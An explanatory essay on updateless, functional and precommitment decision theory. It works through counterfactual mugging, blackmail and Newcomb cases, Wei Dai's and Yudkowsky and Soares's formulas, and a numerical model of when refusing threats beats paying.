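# Current beliefs in updateless and precommitment decision theory: threats and counterfactual cases

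## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it knows what it wants but is unsure what the world is like. In most versions, the agent chooses based on what it believes at the moment of choice. In a smaller family, which its proponents call updateless, the agent follows the rule that looked best from some earlier point, before it learned which situation it was in. An older philosophical literature on precommitment covers when and why people fix their later actions in advance. Both updateless theories and the precommitment literature face the difficult question of how much of its current knowledge an agent should use when it works out what it would have chosen earlier.

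A person finds a blackmail letter on her doormat. The writer, who is very good at predicting people, threatens to publish an embarrassing secret of hers unless she pays $100. (The case follows one in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.) If keeping the secret is worth more than $100 to her, paying looks sensible, since the letter has already arrived and nothing she does now can change that. A friend advises her to do what she would have committed to beforehand, which is to refuse. If she had bound herself last week never to pay a blackmailer, a writer who could predict her would have foreseen the refusal, expected no money and left her alone.

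That conclusion depends on what she imagines her earlier self believing about the writer. If her earlier self already believes that this letter will come whatever she does, committing to refuse would only get her exposed, so she would have committed to paying. If her earlier self knows nothing about this writer, she would probably have committed to refusing, and the commitment would hold even if she has since learned that he writes to everybody and always publishes. The friend is thinking of a responsive threatener, who threatens only people he predicts will give in. A committed threatener makes his threats whatever the target would do, so a reputation for refusing does not deter him.

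### Beliefs, acts and policies

An agent's credence in a claim is its degree of belief in that claim, written as a probability. Suppose a commuter leaves home with credence 0.1 that her train line is closed. This is her prior, the credence she has before seeing the evidence, which here is whether the platform is empty. The platform is empty nine times in ten when the line is closed and one time in ten when it is running. She arrives and finds it empty. Before she looked, the probability that the line was closed and the platform empty was 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that the line was running and the platform empty was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Only these two possibilities remain, and they are equally likely, so her credence that the line is closed rises to 0.5. Decision theorists call this step updating on the evidence. Her current beliefs are the credences she has at the moment of choice,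 after all such updates.

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent, and the expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The commuter's outcomes are easiest to measure in minutes lost, so lower is better. Waiting for the train loses her 20 minutes if the line is running and 60 if it is closed, while the bus loses her 30 either way. On her prior, waiting has an expected loss of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 minutes, so it is better than the bus. Once she sees the empty platform, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes, so the bus is better.

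Taking the bus is an act. A policy is a rule that gives an act for every situation she might find herself in, such as "wait if the platform is busy, take the bus if it is empty". Before she leaves home, she can compare policies and calculate that this one takes an expected 22.2 minutes, against 24 for always waiting and 30 for always taking the bus. Her standpoint of evaluation is the set of beliefs she calculates from. In this example, the best policy judged from home prescribes the act that will look best on the platform, so it makes no difference where she decides. This is because what she would do on an empty platform doesn't affect what happens when the platform is busy.

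That agreement can fail when a predictor is involved. A predictor is anyone who forecasts what an agent would do and acts on the forecast. A simple example is a market trader who knows that a certain customer never walks away from a high price, and so charges her more. Her response to high prices now helps determine whether she is offered them, so she may do better by following a rule of walking away than by choosing the most convenient response to each price. If she does not trust herself to walk away, she can precommit, which means fixing a later action in advance by an outside device or by resolve. For example, she might leave most of her money at home.

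Two theories dominate academic discussion of such choices. Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act whose effects it expects to be best. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, counting its own choice as evidence about everything else. Both agents normally calculate from their current beliefs, but they disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with a visible $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the box if she expected the agent to take only the box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. The causal agent takes both because the contents are already settled. The evidential agent takes only the closed box because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there.

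### Counterfactual mugging

The disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about which outcomes to associate with an act. To isolate the question of which beliefs to use, updateless theorists usually turn to a case that Vladimir Nesov set out on the internet forum LessWrong in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, the forum's stock name for an honest and extremely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

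| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value before the toss | Value once the coin shows tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The figure of $4,950 is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100. For any credence *p* in heads, paying has the higher expected value when 10,000*p* is greater than 100(1 − *p*), which means *p* must exceed 1/101, or just under 1%. Almost any credence held before the toss is well above that threshold. The agent's current credence is below it, because the agent now knows that the coin did not land heads. People can therefore agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether to pay.

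Nesov set up the problem to exclude the easy reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot build a reputation. He also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse, so the agent cannot justify paying on the grounds that a parallel self collects the $10,000. If the agent had known about the game in advance, it could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it failed to pay Omega. Paying would then be better even on current beliefs, because the agent would lose $100 instead of $1,000. But the agent learns of the game only after the toss, so it has no such contract, and whether it pays depends entirely on how it reasons.

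On the usual reading, causal and evidential agents both refuse at this point, although either would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. An updateless agent pays. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on the same forum later in 2009. In its developed form, the agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility on its prior and does what that policy prescribes for its situation. It doesn't need to have committed to the policy in advance.

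Readers of Nesov's post argued both sides in the comments. One defender of paying asked the others to imagine the coin landing heads and Omega apologising that it would have handed over $10,000, but had simulated the agent and seen a refusal. The defender argued that anyone would then wish to be the sort of person who pays, and that someone who wants to be that sort of person had better pay when the time comes. A sceptic replied that the two scenarios are no longer equally probable, since the agent has already lost the toss, and that there is no second round. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the two 0.5s in the calculation come from. They are the right numbers for somebody hearing about the game before the toss, but an agent who uses them after seeing tails needs a reason for calculating with a probability it no longer holds.

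One reason offered is that the habit benefits the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless theory. As the review *On Functional Decision Theory* presents their argument, they judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent, and a blackmail victim who meets this standard refuses to pay. The Effective Altruism Forum post that supplied the blackmail letter suggests that such theories may not compete with causal and evidential decision theory at all, and that "commitment theory" might be a better name for the subject. This suggestion has some merit, since a person can think a commitment wise to make and still doubt that she has reason to act as though she had made it. But the new name does not remove the difficulty about beliefs, because anyone comparing possible commitments also has to calculate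 from some set of credences.

An example from the same comment thread under Nesov's post shows how much the best policy depends on those credences. One reader invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent has a box from which No-mega will emerge with probability *q* and Omega otherwise, and must choose its policy before opening the box. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *q*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *q*, so refusing is the better policy once *q* passes about 0.33. (The reader who worked this out in the thread got 9/29, or 0.31, by entering the $100 as $1,000.) Defenders of paying answered that the agent has met Omega and has no sign of any No-mega. That is true, but the agent had to learn it, and another commenter argued that this creates a problem for the defenders. If the agent must never update, it should use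 the prior it had before it knew which of the two it would face. If it may use what it has learned, it also knows that the coin came up tails, and then paying just loses $100.

A defender can reply that even before any meeting, a No-mega was about as likely as an opposite being who rewards payers, so the two cancel out and the decision depends only on Omega. This may well be correct for an agent with that prior, and it lets the agent pay without using evidence selectively. But it also makes the answer depend on the prior. In practice, people who work through Nesov's case tend to keep the knowledge that Omega exists and is honest, but set aside how the coin fell. This division is easy to make because the story includes a clear moment before the coin toss. The blackmail case has no such moment, so it is harder to tell what knowledge the letter's recipient should set aside.

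### "With your current intelligence"

The general form of the problem came up in the comments on Daniel Kokotajlo's post *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In a commitment race, each party gains by committing before it learns of the other's commitment. Kokotajlo mentioned in the post that he had resolved to be updateless when he first came across the idea, and that he was now glad he had had no way to bind himself. He explained in the comments that he thought, though he was not sure, that every version of updatelessness he knew of would have led him into some disastrous behaviour.

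Another commenter could not see how, because an updateless agent, as they understood it, does not have to make its commitments early, when it knows little. It can wait until it faces blackmail, for example, and then ask what it would have precommitted to if it had thought about such situations beforehand, but "with your current intelligence". The agent would then get the benefits of both early commitment and mature judgement.

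Kokotajlo replied that that hypothetical is hard to specify. A person's current intelligence includes her accumulated wisdom, and part of that wisdom is that this sort of situation has happened and is likely to happen. To leave that part out, she needs to know which parts of her mind to remove. An agent that keeps too much will take it as given that people threaten it, commit to giving in, and so be a coward whom others bully. By "coward", his post means someone who conforms to the incentives others set up, regardless of how those incentives came about. An agent that removes too much will too often commit to things that are "stupid-in-retrospect". As far as he could recall, the proposals he had heard for constructing the hypothetical all failed in different ways, but he added that he had not thought about the matter for some time.

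The first of these failures is the capitulation problem, in which keeping too many current beliefs makes the agent give in to threats, which encourages others to threaten it. The second is the foolish-commitment problem, in which setting aside too many current beliefs binds the agent to policies that its current knowledge shows to be bad. Kokotajlo states the dilemma informally and does not prove that every way of dividing up an agent's knowledge must lead to one failure or the other. The dilemma still means that anyone who recommends acting as one would have committed to act has to specify what the earlier self knows, because the recommendation has no definite content otherwise.

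The other commenter replied by describing a life as a tree that branches at each observation or decision that could have gone differently, given the agent's prior knowledge. Ideally the agent would analyse the whole tree in advance and choose the best commitment for every situation. That is far too much work, so it waits to see which branch it is on and then calculates what the full analysis would have prescribed there. The commenter saw no drawback to this in theory, but conceded that in practice even the reduced calculation is too much, so people fall back on rules of thumb drawn from experience.

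The tree fairly represents how an updateless agent reasons once it has a prior, but Kokotajlo asked what goes into the prior, which the tree takes as given. The answer matters a good deal for the woman with the blackmail letter. If the letter's arrival is a branching point, a policy of refusing can make the letter less likely to arrive. If her prior already includes its arrival, every branch contains the letter, and refusing only gets her secret published.

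## What "current beliefs" contains, and what each theory holds fixed

Whether the woman should pay the blackmailer depended on whether her earlier self already expected the letter. A general formula shows where that belief enters the calculation. Let π stand for a policy, K for the standpoint of evaluation, *o* for a possible outcome and U(*o*) for the utility of that outcome. The value of the policy from that standpoint is

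V(π; K) = Σ P(π ↪ *o*; K) × U(*o*)

with the sum running over every possible outcome. The hooked arrow means "leads to", so P(π ↪ *o*; K) is the probability, for someone with the beliefs in K, that following π would lead to *o*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give nearly the same formula for single acts, with the agent's observations in the place of K. They adapt it from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper.

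Suppose exposure would cost the woman $1,000, and the writer almost never threatens anyone who would refuse. If K includes the letter's arrival, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth −$1,000, so paying is better. If K includes only what she knew the day before, paying is still worth −$100, since a letter will come and she will pay, but refusing is worth close to $0, so refusing is better. Only K differs between the two calculations, which use the same utilities, available policies and opinion of the writer's skill.

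The philosopher James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, holds that decision theories disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". This can cover both a disagreement over whether the arrow stands for evidence or for cause and effect, which divides evidential and causal agents over Newcomb's problem, and a disagreement over what belongs in K. Updateless theories have their own reading of the arrow, but an agent who has lost the toss will pay Omega only if K leaves out how the coin fell.

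### Six parts of what an agent believes

When the woman opens the envelope, she has at least six kinds of belief that bear on her choice. A theory could treat each kind differently, so an agent could keep some of its current beliefs and discard others.

| Part of current beliefs | Example from the blackmail case |
| --- | --- |
| Which branch she is in | The letter has arrived. |
| How common each kind of agent is | About one blackmailer in ten is a committed threatener. |
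| How others' conduct depends on her policy | This writer would have left her alone if he had expected a refusal. |
| Logical facts she has worked out | If each letter costs the writer $30 and asks for $100, he loses money unless more than three recipients in ten pay. |
| Which possibilities she can conceive of | A blackmailer could set up a program that publishes the secret automatically unless she pays. |
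| Her principles for setting priors | With no evidence either way, she gives simpler explanations more credence. |

The sum about the $30 letters differs from ordinary evidence because it follows from prices she already knew. Still, doing the sum may change which policy someone chooses. If she had never thought of anything like the automatic program, her earlier self gave it no probability at all, not even a low one, so she has no old credence to look up. A later proposal, open-minded updatelessness, deals with this kind of case. Her principles for setting priors can change as well. She may once have treated every kind of blackmailer as equally likely and now think that a poor way to start. She then has to decide which principle her imagined earlier self uses.

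These parts are also hard to separate, because one observation can change several of them. Suppose people know that she refuses to pay, and she is unsure whether nine blackmailers in ten are responsive or nine in ten are committed. She gives each hypothesis credence 0.5. A blackmailer then learns her secret. He leaves her alone if he is responsive and sends a letter if he is committed. The probability of a letter is therefore 0.1 if most blackmailers are responsive and 0.9 if most are committed, so receiving one raises her credence that most are committed from 0.5 to 0.9. She might decide to ignore which branch she is in but keep what she knows about blackmailers. That does not settle whether she should use 0.5 or 0.9, because she learned about both her branch and the blackmailers from the same letter.

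### Wei Dai's updateless theory

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes the agent as a computer program, S, that receives a string X containing all of its memories and sensory data and must return a string Y. To choose, the agent considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X. Any larger program that runs S on X would continue with Y as the result. The choice also affects any program containing a different routine that always gives the same answers as S, such as a predictor's model of the agent. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs the agent inside it. If the agent is unsure which universe it inhabits, it considers a list of such programs.

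McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the formula in detail. Let E be a full history of how all the programs on the list run, and U(E) its utility. The expected utility of returning Y on input X is

EU(Y; X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

with the sum running over the possible histories. M is what Dai calls the agent's mathematical intuition. It gives the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y upon receiving X. The agent works out this sum for every possible output and returns the one with the highest total.

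X appears in the formula only to pick out which of the algorithm's possible inputs the agent is choosing a response to. M does not assume that X has occurred, so the agent has not updated on it. A world in which S never receives X keeps its full weight, but it affects the choice only if the agent's output makes a difference there. Otherwise it adds the same amount to every option, so Dai sees no need to set its probability to zero and rescale the others. In his program for counterfactual mugging, S is never asked for money in the branch with the $10,000 prize, but that branch contains a prediction of how S would respond if asked, which is enough to make paying the better output.

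An updateless agent still responds to evidence in everyday cases. Dai's second example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The agent forecasts the colour of each ball as someone draws it, and a logarithmic scoring rule rewards it for accurate probabilities. After a red first ball, the agent still considers every ordering of the ten balls, including those that begin with white. But its forecast after a red ball affects its score only in the orderings that begin with red, and the second ball is also red in 4/9 of those. Its best forecast is therefore a 4/9 probability of red, the same as ordinary updating gives.

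The weights on the world-programs serve much of the purpose of a prior, though the formula doesn't label them as one. As Dai explains, if the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, they amount to a probability distribution over programs plus a utility function for each. The designer writes these into S before S receives any input. The other probabilities, for facts about the programs that S has not deduced, come from mathematical intuition. This is logical uncertainty, and Dai says that how to handle it is an open problem.

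So K is fairly definite in one respect. X contains every memory the agent has, which means that everything it has learned from experience counts as input, including how common committed threateners are. What remains is whatever the designer put in. A comment under Dai's post makes the date of K explicit. It suggests that the agent should return the answer its creator would have entered in a giant lookup table, given enough time and computing power, and it judges those answers by the creator's expected utility at the time of writing the code. (Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory.)

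K is much less definite about mathematics and about what the agent can conceive of. McAllister says the formula ranges over the histories each program might produce "so far as the algorithm or its writers know". The algorithm and its writers could know very different things, particularly if the algorithm has had years to think. He also notes the formalism does not specify how much access M has to the source code of the world-programs. Two agents could both follow Dai's formula exactly and still differ in how many facts they have worked out before applying it.

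In February 2010 Dai published a fix in a follow-up post, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*. The original agent looks for the best output only for the single input it has received. Dai's example was a game in which two copies of the same agent, with the same preferences, receive different inputs, 1 and 2, and win $10 only if one outputs A and the other outputs B. The copy that receives 1 tries to work out what happens if it outputs A, but this depends on what the other copy does on receiving 2. If mathematical intuition doesn't help with that, A and B look equally good to both copies, so they break the tie in the same way and win nothing.

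The repaired theory, UDT1.1, evaluates whole mappings from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, the expected utility of a mapping *f* is

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

and the agent finds the mapping with the highest value, then returns whatever that mapping assigns to X. The game has four mappings. Answering A to both inputs is worth nothing, and so is answering B to both. Answering A to 1 and B to 2 is worth $10, and so is the reverse. The copies still face a tie, but when they break it in the same way they now settle on the same winning mapping. Dai's readers disagreed about whether the original theory really fails here, since a good enough mathematical intuition might already lead one copy to expect B from the other. The repair has the merit of not relying on this.

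UDT1.1 makes the role of the input clearer but keeps K at the same date. M no longer takes X as an argument, and McAllister points out that the agent could do the whole calculation once, before receiving any input, and then look up its answers. The forum's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, uses observations in its definition where Dai uses inputs. Anyone who applies this definition still has to decide which of the agent's beliefs count as observations and choose a probability distribution over world-histories.

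### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares write their theory in notation closer to that of academic philosophy, so it is possible to check exactly what the agent conditions on. They give one formula for each of three theories. In each case the agent picks the act *a* that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

Evidential: E(V | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*)

Causal: E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

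Functional: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

E now means expected value rather than a history, V is utility, *x* is what the agent has observed, and the vertical bar means "given". P is the agent's probability function, and G is a diagram of what depends on what. The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable directly and changes only what is downstream of it in the diagram.

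A causal agent sets the variable for her physical act, while a functional agent sets the variable for the output of her decision procedure when it receives *x*. Her act and an accurate prediction of that output both depend on this second variable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If both work properly, it makes little sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other still gives 7336.

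The condition OBS = *x* appears in the evidential and causal formulas but not in the functional one. A functional agent does not update P on what she sees. Her observation only determines which variable she sets, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as one of the two differences between their theory and causal decision theory. A later formula in their paper looks like an exception, because it includes the condition OBS = full for a functional agent. It concerns a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent sees that both are full. The predictor is right 99% of the time and fills the second box only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

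The arithmetic that follows shows that this must be a slip. Yudkowsky and Soares value taking one box at $990,000, plus a small amount for the one case in a hundred in which the predictor errs and the agent finds the second box empty. An agent who conditioned on seeing a full box would give the empty box no weight and would value one-boxing at exactly $1,000,000. Their method values taking both boxes at $11,000, assuming the agent would also take both if the second were empty. The functional agent therefore takes only the second box. Evidential and causal agents condition on the full box, so they compare $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and take both.

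The review *On Functional Decision Theory* favors taking both boxes because this guarantees $1,000 more, and it does not accept that the wealth of one-boxers proves them rational. Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the value of information. An evidential agent in this problem would pay for a blindfold because she expects to do worse if she sees what is in the box, and they find it alarming that a rational agent should expect to lose by learning something. This argument need not persuade someone who thinks rationality can require different things before and after an observation. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Joyce accepts that kind of inconsistency over time.

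The published formula for functional decision theory chooses an act for one observation, as Dai's 2009 formula did. But in two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy and then applies it to what she has observed. They left this version out for simplicity, and because they think the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents, none of which they discuss. Their preferred theory is therefore closer to UDT1.1 than the published formula is.

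It is harder to say what P already contains before the agent observes *x*. Formally, *x* is a history of observations. If that history goes back to the agent's first experience, P is a prior from before she had learned anything. But Yudkowsky and Soares also allow an agent's model of the world to be a distribution "updated on her observations thus far". In their worked examples, they give the agent a model that accurately describes the problem she faces, including the predictor's methods and error rate, and leave out only what she sees in the box or finds in the post. A real agent would have had to learn what is in that model from experience. Dai's examples have the same feature. His mugging program already contains an honest Omega, although by his definition any knowledge of Omega that the agent has acquired belongs in X.

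G raises a similar question, because it represents how other people's conduct depends on the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent has an accurate diagram and admit that they do not know how she could construct one from observation and experiment. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They also need G to describe what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one, and concede that there is no satisfactory account of reasoning about such impossibilities.

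### Two blackmail cases

Their two blackmail cases show what a functional agent does with these beliefs. In the first, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only if either the house is free of termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. The letter explains this. An evidential agent pays, because once she has the letter, paying is proof that there are no termites. Functional and causal agents refuse, because paying has no effect on the termites.

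*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an earlier version with figures that let us compare policies. An investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks for $100 million on the same terms. A policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, while a policy of refusing has an expected loss of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. Even an evidential agent would refuse if it compared the policies before the message came, so leaving the message out of K is enough to change its answer. The causal agent refuses even with the message in K, because it interprets the arrow differently.

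Setting the letter aside makes more difference in what Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, the only way to stop it is for the victim to send her $1,000 within a day. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Evidential and causal agents both pay once the program is running, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The functional agent refuses, because in the hypothetical where the agent's procedure outputs "refuse", the blackmailer would have foreseen this and never started the program.

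Yudkowsky and Soares then let the blackmailer make mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, against $1,000 for a policy of paying, so the functional agent refuses. She does so even with the letter in her hand, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the secret will now come out. Above an error rate of 0.1% the comparison reverses and she pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as an example of a rate at which she would pay, but refusing would then cost only $110, so the authors probably meant 0.11%.)

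The functional agent's refusal therefore depends on her beliefs about how the blackmailer works, which she keeps in P even though she leaves out the letter's arrival. If she believed that this blackmailer runs the program regardless of what the victim would do, refusing would cost her $1,000,000 under every hypothetical, and she would pay.

Sorting these theories by the six parts of current belief takes some interpretation. The entries for updateless theory follow Dai's definition, which treats all of the agent's memories as part of the input. The entries for functional theory follow the worked examples, because its definition does not specify how much the agent has already learned.

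| Theory | What the agent evaluates | Parts of current belief kept | Parts set aside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential | An act | All six | None |
| Causal | An act | All six, though the agent treats predictions already made as fixed when comparing acts | None |
| Updateless, 2009 | An output for one input | Logical facts and others' dependence on its output, as far as mathematical intuition supplies them; possibilities and principles for priors only as the designer built them in | Which branch it is in; how common each kind of agent is, where it learned this from experience; possibilities and principles acquired later |
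| Updateless, 2010 (UDT1.1) | A whole mapping from inputs to outputs | As in the 2009 version | As in the 2009 version |
| Functional, as printed | An act for one observation | How common each kind of agent is; how others' conduct depends on hers; logical facts; possibilities; principles for priors | Which branch she is in, as shown by the observation in the problem |
| Functional, as its authors prefer it | A policy | As in the printed version | As in the printed version |

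## Keeping current beliefs: why the agent gives in to threats

A small population makes it easier to see which beliefs about blackmailers lead an agent to give in. The example below and its figures are invented.

A politician meets 100 people who each know something embarrassing about her. Twenty-eight are responsive threateners who predict her perfectly, two are committed threateners, and the other 70 are harmless. She loses 1 unit of utility if she gives in to a threat and 10 if she refuses, because everyone who makes a threat carries it out if she refuses.

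| Person she meets | Number in 100 | If she is a payer | If she is a refuser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive threatener | 28 | Threatens her; she loses 1 | Leaves her alone |
| Committed threatener | 2 | Threatens her; she loses 1 | Threatens her; she loses 10 |
| Harmless | 70 | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |

Carrying out a threat also leaves the threatener worse off, which is why responsive threateners avoid refusers. A reader of Mikhail Samin's forum post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* suggested using this as the test of what counts as a threat. By this test, a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage isn't making a threat, because repossession serves the bank's interests even if the prospect of it never gets anyone to pay. Someone who ignores the bank to discourage threats will lose the house. Samin agreed, so the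 30 threateners in the example don't include actors like the bank.

### Reading A: updating on everything

On Reading A, the politician uses all of her current beliefs, including that someone has just threatened her. Suppose she has a firm reputation for refusing. None of the 28 responsive threateners would approach a refuser, so she concludes that this threatener is committed. She would lose 1 by paying and 10 by refusing, so she pays.

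Anyone who can predict her can follow the same reasoning. A responsive threatener foresees that she will take him for a committed one, abandon her refusal and pay, so he threatens her, and her conclusion about him is false. On this reading, his type makes no difference to her choice, because once he has made the threat, she loses 10 units by refusing, whoever he is. She ends up paying all 30 threateners and loses 30 units over the 100 meetings. An agent who refused every time would lose 20.

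Wolfgang Schwarz defends paying in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a victim who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably but not infallibly, and the victim is certain she will never be in a similar position again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. He considers it irrelevant that she might have avoided blackmail by being a different kind of person, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

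Schwarz also doubts that refusers do better in any sense that settles whether refusing is rational. The example partly supports him, because payers do better among people who receive a threat. They lose 1 each, while refusers lose 10. But over all 100 meetings, payers lose 30 in total and refusers lose 20. Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to count the threats an agent avoids, if she avoids them because of her own dispositions. He says this amounts to asking which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to give it the best life overall. But he is not convinced that this makes refusing rational for someone who already has the letter.

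He adds that the engineer could get the same protection by changing what the agent cares about. Suppose the politician is so proud that she loses an extra 10 units to humiliation if she gives in. She now loses 11 by paying and 10 by refusing, so she refuses while using all her current beliefs, and the responsive threateners leave her alone. This is a good reply to the claim that only an updateless agent can deter blackmail. But the engineer still has to choose a standpoint from which to evaluate whether pride is worth installing. That depends on how many threateners it would deter and how many would carry on regardless.

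An agent who pays on Reading A may still understand deterrence. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, evidential and causal agents would both pay for the chance to bind themselves to refuse before the blackmail starts. In the example, the politician would pay up to 0.1 units per meeting for this, since it would cut her average loss from 0.3 to 0.2. But the threat has already arrived, and she has not bound herself.

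### Reading B: treating the frequency of threats as fixed

On Reading B, the politician does choose her policy in advance. She sets aside the question of whether this particular person will threaten her and asks which rule is best for meetings in general. But she has always paid in the past, and from experience she knows that 30 meetings in 100 lead to a threat. She uses that figure to evaluate both policies:

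Refusing: 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 lost per meeting

Paying: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 lost per meeting

She therefore "precommits" to giving in. In the general formula for the value of a policy, her standpoint of evaluation K includes the claim that a threat comes with probability 0.3 whichever policy she follows. She chose a policy without assuming that a threat had arrived, as the updateless theorist asked, and she still gives in to everyone who threatens her. This form of the capitulation problem is the most awkward one for updateless theories.

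The problem seems to depend little on how likely the agent thinks threats are, although Kokotajlo described it as a problem for agents who believe that threats are likely. If threats come with any fixed probability *f*, the expected loss is 10*f* from refusing and *f* from giving in, so the loss from refusing is always ten times as large. An agent who thinks that only one meeting in a million leads to a threat will still commit to giving in if she thinks that refusers are threatened just as often.

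This reasoning can also undo a policy of refusing that works well. Suppose the politician has a colleague who has always refused, and who has therefore received only two threats in 100 meetings. If the colleague treats that frequency as fixed, he calculates that he loses 0.2 per meeting by refusing and would lose only 0.02 by paying, so he switches to paying. The 28 responsive threateners, whom his refusals had deterred, now start to threaten him too. He loses 0.3 per meeting, which is fifteen times what he expected and more than he was losing before.

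The politician has always paid, so nothing that happens will reveal her mistake. She expects 30 threats in 100 meetings and keeps receiving 30. Her belief accurately forecasts what will happen to her, but she can't use it to work out what would happen if she refused, because it already depends on her paying.

### Reading C: letting threats depend on the policy

On Reading C, the politician holds fixed the number of people of each type and works out how many threats each policy would bring. If she pays, all 30 threateners approach her, and she loses 0.3 per meeting as before. If she refuses, only the two committed threateners approach her. She then loses 2 × 10 = 20 over 100 meetings, or 0.2 per meeting, so she commits to refusing.

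This result depends on the number of committed threateners. Suppose five are committed and 25 are responsive, so there are still 30 threateners. Paying still costs an average of 0.3 units per meeting, but refusing now costs 0.5. Over 100 meetings, refusing saves her the 25 units she would have paid to responsive threateners, but she loses 10 units instead of 1 to each of the five committed ones, an extra 45 units. Paying is therefore the better policy by 20 units.

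| Committed threateners among the 30 | Loss per meeting from refusing | Loss per meeting from paying | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Either |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Pay |
| 30 | 3.0 | 0.3 | Pay |

The break-even point is three committed threateners out of 30 because paying costs a tenth as much as refusing. In general, refusing is better when the committed share of all threateners is smaller than the cost of paying divided by the cost of refusing. The number of harmless people doesn't affect this. The last row of the table gives the same figures as Reading B, so an agent who treats the frequency of threats as fixed behaves as if every threatener were committed.

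Mistakes by responsive threateners harm a refuser as much as extra committed threateners would. If each of the 28 responsive threateners has a probability *e* of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, the expected loss from refusing is 0.2 + 2.8*e* per meeting. This reaches 0.3 when *e* is 1/28, or about 3.6%. The functional agent made the same kind of comparison in the mechanical blackmail case.

Agents on Readings B and C both rely on what they know now about other people. The politician's mistake on Reading B is to treat the frequency of threats as fixed when it depends partly on her own policy. She can check any belief of this kind by asking whether it would still be true if she followed a different policy. If it would not, she has to recalculate it for each policy she considers. An agent who does this correctly may still give in, because giving in is correct when five of the 30 threateners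 are committed.

However, the number five has to be right. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar qualification about functional decision theory, which they claim does best in "fair problems", where the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. An agent who chose her policy using an old, mistaken count of committed threateners might do worse than one who paid.

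A payer also has trouble finding out how many threateners are committed. All 30 approach her, and the responsive and committed ones behave alike, so the number committed could be anything from none to 30. If she considers every number equally likely, she expects 15 and calculates that she would lose 1.5 per meeting by refusing. She therefore keeps paying and learns nothing more about the mix. A refuser can count the committed threateners from the threats she receives, so the politician would do well to ask people known for refusing how often they are threatened.

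### Where committed threateners come from

The politician's check on Reading B can also be used against Reading C. A threatener can choose to become committed, and he has good reason to if people give in to committed threateners. The number of committed threateners may then depend on how people respond to them, just as the frequency of threats does.

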